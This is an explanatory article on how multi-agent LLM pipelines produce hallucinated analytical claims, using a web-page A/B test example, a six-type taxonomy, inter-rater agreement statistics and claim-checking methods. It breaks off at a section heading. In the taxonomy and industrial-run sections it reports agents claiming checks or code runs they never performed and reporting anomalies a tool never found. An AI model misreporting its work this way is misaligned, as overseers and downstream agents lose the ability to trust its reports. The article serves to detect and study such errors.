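# Hallucinated analytical claims in multi-agent LLM pipelines: how they are detected and classified, and why agreement between agents does not establish correctness

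## What is a hallucinated analytical claim, and how does a multi-agent pipeline produce one?

A hallucinated claim is a statement that a language model presents as established even though the relevant evidence contradicts it or does not support it. Familiar examples are invented quotations and wrong dates, which a reader can look up. A less obvious example in analytical work is a conclusion that goes further than the data allow, even though the data are real and correctly copied. When several language models divide the work, this unsupported conclusion can pass through a calculation, a written summary and a review, and reach the final report with every agent's approval.

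### Agents and pipelines

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an agent as such a model plus the software that lets it act, including tools, memory and a way of exchanging messages. The guide reserves the word for systems that choose their own next step, and uses "workflow" for a predefined series of model calls. Research on errors mostly ignores this distinction. In the looser usage, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, whose output other components use, and a pipeline is any arrangement in which some agents' output becomes other agents' input.

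Multi-agent pipelines commonly arrange their agents in one of four ways. In a sequential chain, each agent works from the previous one's output. An orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to specialists and assembles their results. Independent voters answer the same question separately, and a last step counts or merges their answers. In a discussion group, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. All four are now available ready-made. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that sequential, concurrent, group-chat and manager-led patterns were stable in its toolkit, along with a "handoff" pattern in which agents transfer control to each other as the context requires.

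People build multi-agent systems because they sometimes work much better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs under matched computing budgets. On a financial-analysis benchmark, an orchestrator with specialists scored 0.631, against 0.349 for the single agent. On a planning game, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. The paper also identifies a drawback of splitting work between agents: they must compress the task's history into messages, which loses information, whereas a single agent keeps the whole history in one memory. This loss matters a good deal for analytical claims.

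Which information gets lost depends on what each agent receives. In a chain, typically only the first agent reads the original documents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a financial pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in which every agent after the first, including the reviewer, had only its predecessor's text. Reid and colleagues note that specialists working under an orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. Voters and discussion groups usually start from the same material, so the evidence is at least available to them.

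The structure of a pipeline does not make any of this inevitable, though. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, gave the final agent in every design they tested the original question, the source document and the other agents' answers. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, went further by using a reviewer that could run code and already had the expected answer. "Reviewer" can therefore mean an agent that checks a draft against the data or one that checks whether the draft reads well.

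### Five statements about a web page

Suppose a company tests a new web page. 40 of the 400 visitors who saw the old page bought something (10%), as did 48 of the 400 who saw the new one (12%). A chain of agents turns these counts into a report.

| Agent | Statement | What the counts supply | What else the statement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "purchases rose from 10% to 12%" | Both rates | Nothing |
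| Calculation | "a 20% relative rise" | (12 − 10) / 10 = 20% | Nothing |
| Interpretation | "the new page increases purchases" | A higher rate in one group of visitors | Grounds for crediting the page, and not chance or a difference between the two groups |
| Interpretation | "because customers trust the new design" | Nothing about trust | Some measure of trust, and a link from trust to buying |
| Writing | "it should be introduced abroad" | Nothing about other countries | Evidence on foreign customers, costs and the company's aims |

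A fifth agent reviews the text without the counts and approves all of it.

The counts of 40 and 48 buyers are recorded observations. The 20% is a derived figure, which anyone can recompute from the observations by a stated rule. The last three statements are analytical claims, which interpret, explain or conclude. The boundaries between these categories are not entirely sharp. "Rose" is already a loose comparison, since the two groups are different people and nobody's purchases went up. The sentence is accurate if "rose" means that the rate was higher in the second group. A 20% relative rise and a rise of two percentage points also describe the same difference, although the first sounds bigger.

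A derived figure can also depend on choices that the text doesn't state. Dutta and colleagues use the running example of a statement that the ratings of low-budget horror films have almost no relation to their budgets, with a correlation of −0.1259. The number depends on what counts as low-budget, but the statement omits the threshold. An agent had to try different cut-offs before its code reproduced the figure. The web-page percentages are a convenient example partly because they involve no such choice.

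An analysis can legitimately go beyond the data, since companies commission one to learn more than the counts. Human analysts do this constantly. Dutta and colleagues took 2,398 question-and-answer pairs from published data analyses and had agents search for code that would derive each answer from the accompanying files. The agents succeeded for 1,420. Most of the failures occurred because the files had changed since publication, or because the published statement did not follow directly from them and probably rested on something the author knew from elsewhere. The human author may well have had good grounds for such a statement, but the interpretation agent in the web-page chain has only two percentages and an instruction to interpret them.

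This is roughly how the claim arises, and no component has to fail. The instruction requires an explanation, the input contains none, and a remark about customer trust is a plausible continuation of a text about web design. The writing agent then receives the remark in the same form as the percentages, with nothing to show that the percentages were counted and the remark was guessed. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, set up this situation deliberately. Each of their five agents had to write a "verified" summary for the next, but in the basic version it received only the previous agent's text and nothing to verify it with. The reviewer of the web-page report is in much the same position. It can confirm that 12 is 20% more than 10 and that no paragraph contradicts another, but it doesn't have the material to check whether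 anyone measured trust.

### False and unsupported

The new page may really increase purchases, and trust may be the reason. The claim would then be true but still hallucinated, because nothing in its evidence scope supports it. The evidence scope is the data, documents and tool results that a claim is checked against, which here consists of four numbers. Adding a well-made customer survey to that scope could change whether the trust claim counts as hallucinated, even if its wording stayed the same.

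This usage goes back to research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any passage that the source document did not support as hallucinated, whether or not it was true. When one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never gave the year, they called that a factual hallucination. Over 90% of the material that the systems they studied added from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found that much of the content that could not be inferred from the source was consistent with world knowledge, and sometimes useful as background. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, record the terms that grew out of this work, in which factuality means a match with the real world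 and faithfulness means a match with the input.

Some researchers don't count a claim as hallucinated just because it is unsupported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that the verdict depends on the chosen reference. If a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the answer that he is fictional and has no address contradicts the passage but agrees with the real world. They therefore ask evaluators to state what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) contains a similarly narrow rule for question answering, under which a correct detail is not a hallucination just because the reference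 answer omits it.

The narrow rule is sensible for question answering, where a reference answer may be one line long and it would be unreasonable to penalise a model for adding information. But readers of a data analysis take its conclusions to rest on the data presented. "Because customers trust the new design" appears to rest on data from 800 visitors, who supplied no information about trust. The narrow rule would label that claim unknown and not count it as a hallucination. The wider rule would count it, but would also flag sound background knowledge unless the analysis said where that knowledge came from or made a weaker claim. "Customers may trust the new design more" is not a hallucination, because it is presented as conjecture. Liu and colleagues similarly say that a checker that breaks text into single claims must not change "likely true" to "true".

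False and unsupported claims need to be counted separately because one kind can become less common while the other becomes more common. Jang and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind answers to medical exam questions, and separated claims that a reference could refute from claims that no reference could either support or refute. With one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, replacing the single agent with a panel of three specialists and a moderator reduced the refutable share from 5.6% to 4.9% but raised the uncheckable share from 14.7% to 17.4%. An evaluation that counted only false claims would have shown an improvement and missed the rise in uncheckable ones.

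### Consistency, agreement and correctness

The reviewer's approval shows that the report is consistent. An agent can be consistent with itself, giving the same answer each time, or with other agents. A claim is correct if it matches the evidence or the facts, and no amount of either kind of consistency can establish that.

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked small models medical questions in five different wordings. Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards, gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings of 77 out of 200 licensing-exam questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that agents that behaved consistently over repeated runs were more often right overall. This relation failed on hard questions, where 52 of 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. About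 30% of those 52 were correct answers in an unexpected wording, and "hard" meant questions that most models missed, so the high error rate was partly a result of the definition. Even so, repeated runs did not guard against error on the hard questions, where a user would most want a check.

Agreement between agents needs a measure, because some of it arises by chance. Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), P_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree, and P_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label:

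$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For example, two reviewers judge the same 100 claims. Both call 60 supported, both call 20 unsupported, and they split on the remaining 20, ten in each direction. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each reviewer calls 70% of the claims supported, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The survey *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with a similar gap, where raw agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.59. The formula assumes that the same two raters judge every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that evaluations with a rotating pool of model judges break that assumption, and that this often goes unreported.

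Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It measures correctness only when one of them supplies the reference label, the verdict that counts as right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnosed why a pupil had gone wrong in 100 excerpts of mathematics tutoring. Kappa was .755 to .781 between the models, but .524 to .597 between each model and the experts' agreed verdict. The two experts' own kappa was only .588 before they settled their differences, so part of the gap may come from the reference rather than the models. Still, anyone who saw only the kappas between models would have badly overestimated how well the models matched human judgement.

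Agents can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about the reasons for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average. The medical concepts they cited in support overlapped by less than 9% on average, measured as shared concepts divided by all concepts that either model cited. Some of that difference must come from which concepts each model chose to mention, since two doctors can mention different symptoms and mean the same illness. Still, two agents that both endorse "the new page increases purchases" may have no reasons in common.

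The web-page reviewer approves all five statements, while an analyst with the counts would accept the first two as they stand and hold back the other three. They agree on two out of five, so P_o is 0.4. Chance agreement is also 0.4 (1.0 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6), so kappa is 0. It would be 0 if the analyst held back any number of statements from one to five, because a rater that always gives the same verdict provides no information about the items. Kappa can be 0 even when raw agreement is high. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes two raters, one saying yes every time and the other 98% of the time, who agree on 98% of items with a kappa of 0.00. If a second web-page reviewer also approved everything, the two would agree on every statement, but the kappa between them would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

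## Into what types can hallucinated analytical claims be sorted?

Sorting claims by what is wrong with them helps to decide what to do about them. Of the three web-page statements that go beyond the counts, the causal one needs better wording, the trust one needs new evidence, and the advice to expand abroad may not belong in the report.

### Six types and their tests

Many of the distinctions below appear in published schemes under other names. The table uses an invented variant where the original web-page report has no example of a type.

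| Type | Test | Web-page example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated observation | The claim reports something as observed, but the evidence scope has no such item, or a different one | "52 of the 400 visitors to the new page bought something" |
| Wrong derivation | The inputs are in the evidence scope, but the calculation gives another result | "a 17% relative rise" (2 divided by 12 instead of by 10) |
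| Over-interpretation | The evidence supports a weaker version of the same claim | "the new page increases purchases" |
| Unsupported inference | The evidence supports no version of the claim, because it has no information on something the claim introduces | "because customers trust the new design" |
| Breach of task logic | The claim would stand if the task had different rules | "the new page won the test", where company rules require a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one test in twenty |
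| False attribution | The named source did not say it, or the log does not show the work | "checked against the sales counts", from a reviewer that never received them |

A sentence can contain several claims, so a checker has to separate them first. For each claim, the checker looks up the reported items, repeats any calculation and then tries a weaker wording, stopping at the first failure, so each claim gets at most one label for its content. Breach of task logic concerns the task's rules, and false attribution concerns the claim's origin, so either can occur alongside a content error.

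A fabricated observation reports something its source does not contain, while a wrong derivation draws a wrong conclusion from real material. *See and Remember* (2026), which studies agents that navigate websites, uses "hallucination" only for answers containing information absent from the page, and not for answers that combine real page content wrongly. Both are hallucinated claims in the wider sense. Misread numbers count as fabricated observations. In a case from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent reported an improvement of 6.2% after opening a paper whose abstract gave 2.8%. The agent may have confused two numbers rather than made one up, but the label describes the error, not its cause.

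Over-interpretation and unsupported inference are harder to separate, because both leave a gap between evidence and conclusion. The causal claim could also be described as an inference that lacks a premise about how the company chose who saw which page. The practical test is whether the evidence supports a weaker, narrower or less certain claim about the same subject. "The new page increases purchases" is an over-interpretation because the counts do support "a larger share of those who saw the new page bought something". The trust claim is an unsupported inference because the counts don't support even a cautious version of it.

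A claim breaches task logic if it is wrong under the task's rules but would be correct under different rules, given the same evidence. For example, "the new page won the test" would be correct if the rule were that the page with the higher rate wins. An agent can also breach task logic without making a hallucinated claim. If the extraction agent had been told only to copy the counts but also wrote "a 20% relative rise", it would have exceeded its instructions, even though the figure was correct.

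One type is false attribution to work that was not done. Detecting it requires a log of what the agents did, because the data alone cannot reveal it. *VIDEE* (2025), a study of agents for text analysis, describes an agent that presented findings as if it had run its code. The evaluation instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) include a check for claimed verification, cross-checking or research that has no corresponding evidence in the log. This type is particularly harmful in a pipeline because an agent that reads "checked against the data" may skip its own check.

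### Four kinds of over-interpretation

"The new page increases purchases" is a causal claim drawn from an association. Whether it is justified depends largely on how visitors came to see one page or the other. If the company assigned them at random, systematic differences between the groups are no longer a likely explanation, but chance still is. If the two pages were equally good, over a third of tests this size would still show a gap of two percentage points or more in one direction or the other. Random assignment would therefore make a causal reading legitimate in principle, but the claim would still be stated with far too much confidence.

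Another type is a sample read as a population, where the claim covers people, places or periods that the data do not. An example is "The new page will sell more abroad" when the data include no foreign sales. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse, though the newest ones tested date from early 2025.

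Dropped uncertainty can be as small as one missing word, such as "may" or "suggests". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to raise the certainty of a text when rewriting it. People do this too, and the paper cites earlier research in which media outlets inflated about 30% of the scientific findings they passed on. This fault is fairly easy to turn into questions for a checker. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions on whether a summary omits the source's hedges and whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact.

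When an agent reads an attributed opinion as fact, it leaves out who holds the opinion. For example, "The design team considers the new page more trustworthy" becomes "the new page is more trustworthy". False attribution is a different error, in which the text names the wrong source, as in "customers consider the new page more trustworthy". The first error can be fixed by restoring the missing source, but a false attribution requires correcting the source named.

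### Overconfidence in newsroom tools

The most detailed evidence on lost speakers comes from journalism. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked three tools five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case with page numbers. Each tool worked with sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers read the 40 responses sentence by sentence and coded each hallucination by category and severity, using an existing taxonomy.

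Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. These were 4 of ChatGPT's 10 responses, 6 of Gemini's 15 and 2 of the 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Affected responses contained an average of four hallucinations for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, or about 36 in total, two thirds of them from Gemini. The researchers graded half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

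The taxonomy had categories for errors such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but almost every hallucination fell under "miscellaneous". The researchers found two recurring patterns among these. The tools confidently described documents in ways the text did not support, for instance by saying that an article was for a general audience. They also turned attributed claims into general ones, for instance by presenting a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. In the six-type scheme, the invented audience is an unsupported inference and the restated opinion is an over-interpretation.

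Hagar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", because their own results include several fabricated quotations. The ranking of the tools is also uncertain. With 10 to 15 responses per tool, chance could explain much of the gap, and the researchers describe their findings as directional. They suggest that NotebookLM's citations may have kept it closer to the documents, but the tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents, which could also explain the result. The paper reports no overall hallucination rate for each document-set size, but ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated at every size on a question about two specific documents.

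The pattern of errors is more convincing than the rates because it appeared in all three tools, but it rests on one annotator and one topic. A much larger study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), points in a similar direction. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in a third of them and major accuracy problems in a fifth.

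### Other ways to sort

Schemes for agents often classify something other than the fault in the claim. For example, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, sort an agent's actions by what they are unfaithful to: the task instructions, the interaction history, or the agent's observations of its environment. To provoke such actions repeatably, they recorded agents at work, cut each record off just before a risky decision, and asked different models for the next step. In one case, an agent asked a colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asked which department had organised the meeting. The answer was not in the record. DeepSeek-chat named the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

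Zhang and colleagues tested models in six kinds of risky situation. Models from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated in 26% to 44% of the frozen cases overall, in 35% to 65% of those with an unreachable goal, and in at most 15% of those with a distracting pop-up. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose risky moments. An LLM judge scored the cases, and three candidate judges matched human labels on 76% to 77% of a 160-case sample.

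Sorting hallucinations by what the agent disregarded helps an engineer trace an error to a specific input. It is too coarse for analytical claims, because an invented purchase count and a causal reading of the real count both fall under "unfaithful to observations". MIRAGE-Bench also treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, so a true but unsupported explanation of why customers bought more would be hard to classify.

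Lin and colleagues' survey sorts hallucinations into five types by the stage at which the agent goes wrong: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. It lists eighteen causes under these types, such as poor tool documentation, over-compressed memories and badly timed messages. In this scheme, execution hallucinations are claims that the agent completed steps it never performed. The trust claim would be a reasoning hallucination when the interpretation agent writes it, and a communication hallucination when that agent passes it on as reliable. The sentence is the same both times, so nobody could assign these labels from the final report alone. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also sorts by where in the research process the failure occurs, whereas *AgentHallu* (2026) derived its categories from 140 recorded runs.

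A scheme for multi-agent pipelines in particular comes from Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, who studied 225 runs of agents that monitor and maintain industrial equipment. Its types differ in what a checker must have at hand:

- A factual hallucination contradicts known data, and a single step is enough to reveal it.
- A referential one mentions an earlier result or object that never appeared, and a logical one draws a conclusion that does not follow. Both require the preceding steps.
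- A procedural one skips a required step or claims a step that never happened, so the checker needs the prescribed procedure.
- A scope hallucination goes beyond the agent's role, even if the content is correct.

Human reviewers assigned 247 type labels across these runs. Procedural was the most common type at 38.5%, and logical accounted for 8.5%. Many of the tasks involved retrieving sensor data or creating work orders, which leaves less to interpret, so the low logical share doesn't show that over-interpretation is rare in analysis.

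### Why annotators disagree

Annotators rarely disagree when they have a verified answer to check against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the responses of 17 models against verified answers, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement falls as the categories become finer. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, reports a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer is hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the fine type. *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that interpret images, has twelve categories. Pairs of annotators who checked its labels gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of samples, and they disagreed mostly about the type of hallucination rather than whether a passage was hallucinated.

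In the industrial runs, the kappa between an LLM judge and the human reviewers was 0.66 for scope, 0.61 for procedural and 0.60 for factual hallucinations, but only 0.21 for logical and 0.18 for referential ones. The judge and reviewers agreed on logical hallucinations in 90% of the runs, mainly because both usually found none, but the judge caught only 4 of the 21 that the reviewers found. Badave and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to real ambiguity, since qualified people can disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference.

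The judge's instructions may also be partly responsible. The paper defines a logical hallucination as a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, but the judge's prompt describes it as one that contradicts earlier reasoning or known facts. A causal claim based only on an association doesn't follow from the data but contradicts neither, so a judge that followed the prompt literally would not flag it.

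Interpretive types are especially hard to label consistently because annotators assume different premises without stating them. For example, companies usually assign visitors at random when they compare two pages. An annotator who knows this may accept a causal reading of the web-page result and object only to its certainty. Another, who considers only the four numbers, will call it an association read as a cause. They disagree about what belongs to the evidence scope, which a written statement of the scope would probably settle but more training in the definitions would not.

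When the fault is subtle, even whether a passage is hallucinated can be in dispute. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 2,524 passages that human annotators had marked as hallucinated and a detector had missed completely. The model attributed 64% of the misses to annotator mistakes, 14% to overgeneralisation and 11% to unsupported detail. No expert checked this sorting, so 64% is how often GPT-5.4 rejected the human label, and the annotators' actual error rate may differ.

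### Double labels and the limits of detail

Nearly half of the hallucinated industrial runs had more than one type of hallucination. A run contains many statements, so this alone does not prove that single claims need two labels, but some clearly do. In one run, a user asked about anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the summarising agent reported that anomalies "were detected". This claim needs two labels because it fabricates an observation, the anomalies, and also refers to detection work that never produced a result.

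A claim's content and its stated basis can both be wrong. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an agent correctly described the normal dome shape of a patient's diaphragm on an X-ray. After receiving a false finding attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the dome shape was lost, as though it had seen this in the image. The new description contradicts the image and most likely came from the false finding. An auditor who recorded only the fabricated observation would miss that the agent had deferred to another source.

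A claim can fit more than one type, so it is better to record every label that applies but count each claim once. Claims should be separated first, as the advice to introduce the web page abroad shows. That advice assumes that foreign customers will react like those in the test, which treats a sample as a population. It also assumes that expansion suits the company's costs and aims, which is an unsupported inference. If the company asked only which page sold more, the recommendation breaches the task logic as well.

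Finer types are useful when they lead to different checks or repairs. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that checks mathematical optimisation models written by language models, sorts errors by the part of the model they affect, such as the objective, the constraints or the program code. Its subtypes for code errors match the checks it runs. The four kinds of over-interpretation are also useful because each needs a different edit: describing an association, naming the group measured, attributing the claim to its speaker or restoring the uncertainty.

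The small number of cases also limits how finely the types can be divided. The industrial data contain only 17 referential labels, between zero and seven for each of six models, which is too few to compare the models meaningfully. Dividing "sample read as population" further into countries, age groups and time periods would leave even fewer cases in each type and give annotators more to disagree about. The correction would also be the same for each subtype, since the writer would only need to name the group that the data cover.

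## How is an analytical claim checked against its evidence?

The reviewer of the web-page report approved all five statements because it had nothing to compare them with. A checker that receives the counts can make that comparison. The usual procedure is to split the text into single claims, define which evidence to use, look up or recompute what each claim rests on, give each claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

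### Checking the web-page report

The report consists of five short statements, so splitting it is easy. The evidence scope is the four counts: 40 buyers among 400 visitors to the old page, and 48 among 400 visitors to the new one. The checker should set this scope before looking for support. A web search would find studies of trust and online shopping, but none would be about these 800 visitors.

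The two percentages and the 20% relative rise need only arithmetic, and both statements pass. "The new page increases purchases" needs a statistical test as well, because it implies that the gap of two percentage points is more than chance. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the company repeated the test with new visitors:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

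The gap is 2 points and the standard error is about 2.2 points, so their ratio, z, is about 0.9. Analysts conventionally call a difference statistically significant when z is at least 1.96. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −2.3 to +6.3 points, so the new page could plausibly lose the company two buyers per hundred visitors or gain it six. The "20% rise" is consistent with anything from a 19% fall to a 78% rise. If the rates stayed at 10% and 12%, the company would need about 1,900 visitors per page before the interval excluded zero.

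The figures are therefore correct, but they don't establish an effect. They don't refute one either, since most of the interval lies above zero, so the claim "The new page makes no difference" would also fail the check. A checker therefore needs verdicts besides true and false.

| Verdict | When it applies | Web-page example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence establishes the claim as worded | "a 20% relative rise" |
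| Contradicted | The evidence shows something else | "52 of the 400 visitors to the new page bought something" |
| Unsupported | The evidence neither establishes the claim nor rules it out | "the new page increases purchases" |
| Cannot be determined | The claim is too vague to check, or the checker cannot open the evidence | "the new page did well", with no standard for "well" |

Splitting a text into claims became common practice with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split generated biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used no reference text. It sampled several answers to the same question from one model and flagged sentences that the other answers did not support. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models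 Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined this idea by grouping the answers by meaning before comparing them. Comparing answers is useful when no evidence is available, but it misses any error that recurs in every answer, as a plausible remark about customer trust might. Newer checkers for agents still use atomic claims, but check them against the documents or data the agent used instead of Wikipedia.

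### When splitting loses the causal link

Suppose the writing agent had written, "The new design raised purchases from 10% to 12%." A careless splitter could turn this into three claims: there is a new design, the purchase rate on the old page was 10%, and the rate on the new page was 12%. The counts and the task description support all three, so the sentence scores 100%, even though none of the claims includes its only doubtful part, the word "raised". A careful splitter would add a fourth claim, that the new design caused the difference.

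In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) made this link a separate item to check. They work at Cresta, a company whose software analyses conversations between businesses and their customers. A user might ask why customers chose a certain insurance plan, and the software might answer, "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". In the conversation behind that claim, the customer mentions wanting a particular dentist and then agrees to change plans, but never says that the dentist was the reason for the change.

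Their annotators checked such a claim in four steps:

1. They looked for the words with a concrete meaning, such as "plan" and "dentist", in the conversation.
2. They looked for explicit or implied evidence for descriptive words, such as "specific".
3. They did the same for words that interpret the customer's behaviour or feelings, such as "chose" or "frustrated".
4. They set the meaning of the words aside and checked only the relation between them, which here is whether the dentist was the reason for the choice.

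A claim counted as factual only if it passed every step. Agreement between two annotators rose from a kappa of 0.28 without these instructions to 0.58 with them. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims that annotators could not settle without making their own assumptions, including 31 about feelings and 53 about relations. The fourth step thus helped annotators notice causal claims but often did not let them decide whether those claims were factual, and the published benchmark of 410 claims leaves out the hardest ones.

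Shin and colleagues also gave the steps to 17 language models as instructions. With the steps, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had an F1 score of 0.86 at finding non-factual claims, compared with 0.80 with a one-sentence instruction. F1 is high only when a judge finds most of the non-factual claims and raises few false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.82 with the one-sentence instruction to 0.76 with the steps. The researchers had adapted the format of the instructions only to o1, so the steps may suit other models better after some rewording.

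The standard of proof for a causal link is low, however. In one example from the instructions, a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, and the judge is to conclude that the customer "must have been annoyed by the slow delivery". That is the most likely reading, but the complaint could be about something else, so the conversation strictly supports only "may have been annoyed". A judge that followed this example when reading the web-page report might well accept the claim that the new page increases purchases.

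### Two rounds of checking for research agents

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* sorts their failures into four groups, which it calls PING. Propagation failures occur when a later step builds on an earlier hallucination. Intent failures occur when the agent misreads the request or ignores part of it. Noise-induced failures occur when the agent finds relevant evidence but does not use it. Grounding failures are claims that the sources do not support, and the paper checks for these in two rounds.

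The first round checks claims in the final report against the documents that the report cites, and claims in the agent's intermediate notes against everything the agent retrieved. A program cuts these documents into blocks of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant to the claim. A small model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another then checks the claim against these blocks. If it is more than 99% confident that the claim follows, the claim passes. A larger and more expensive language model judges the claims that don't pass.

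Only claims that fail the first round go to the second. If a claim came with a citation, the checker now compares it with every document the agent retrieved. If one of the uncited documents supports it, the claim is a misattribution and needs a new citation. Otherwise it counts as a fabrication and needs to be removed or rewritten. "Fabrication" here includes over-interpreting a real document as well as inventing something.

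Intermediate notes that fail the first check get a different second check. The judge compares them with similar claims that have already passed, and can accept them as reflections, common knowledge or reasonable next inferences. An exemption like this is probably necessary, because an agent's plans and reflections don't appear in any document. But it also lets over-interpretations pass easily, because "the new page increases purchases" looks much like a reasonable next inference from two purchase rates.

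The researchers applied the check to six agents using DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions. In the table, "ungrounded" is the sum of fabricated and misattributed claims, and "neglected" is the share of the user's requirements that the agent did not address.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Ungrounded | Neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
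| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

Salesforce's agent had the second-lowest fabrication rate but the highest share of ungrounded claims, because it often cited the wrong document. It also had the lowest score for unused evidence, 0.10 compared with 0.48 for Grok on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because it retrieved less. Propagation affected fewer than 2% of the planned steps in every agent whose plans were visible.

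These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers chose questions that provoke hallucinations. They took the 75 questions on which two other agents had done worst and added 25 altered so that no answer existed. Gemini's agent recognised none of the 25 as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of them, but got none of the 25 answerable short questions right. An agent can therefore avoid some unsupported claims by declining to answer, and a grounding rate alone does not penalise this.

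The checker makes mistakes too. It gave the right verdict on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a collection of simple statements about Wikipedia content, and on 87.3% in a collection of scientific claims. Neither collection closely resembles the conclusions an agent draws from many search results, so the researchers had two annotators review 20 research runs containing about 8,800 claims, actions and other units. The annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the units at first, then in 46% and finally 4% as the instructions were revised. The researchers used the same 20 runs to improve the checker and to measure it, so the error rate on new runs is probably higher than 4%.

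### Making agents record their evidence

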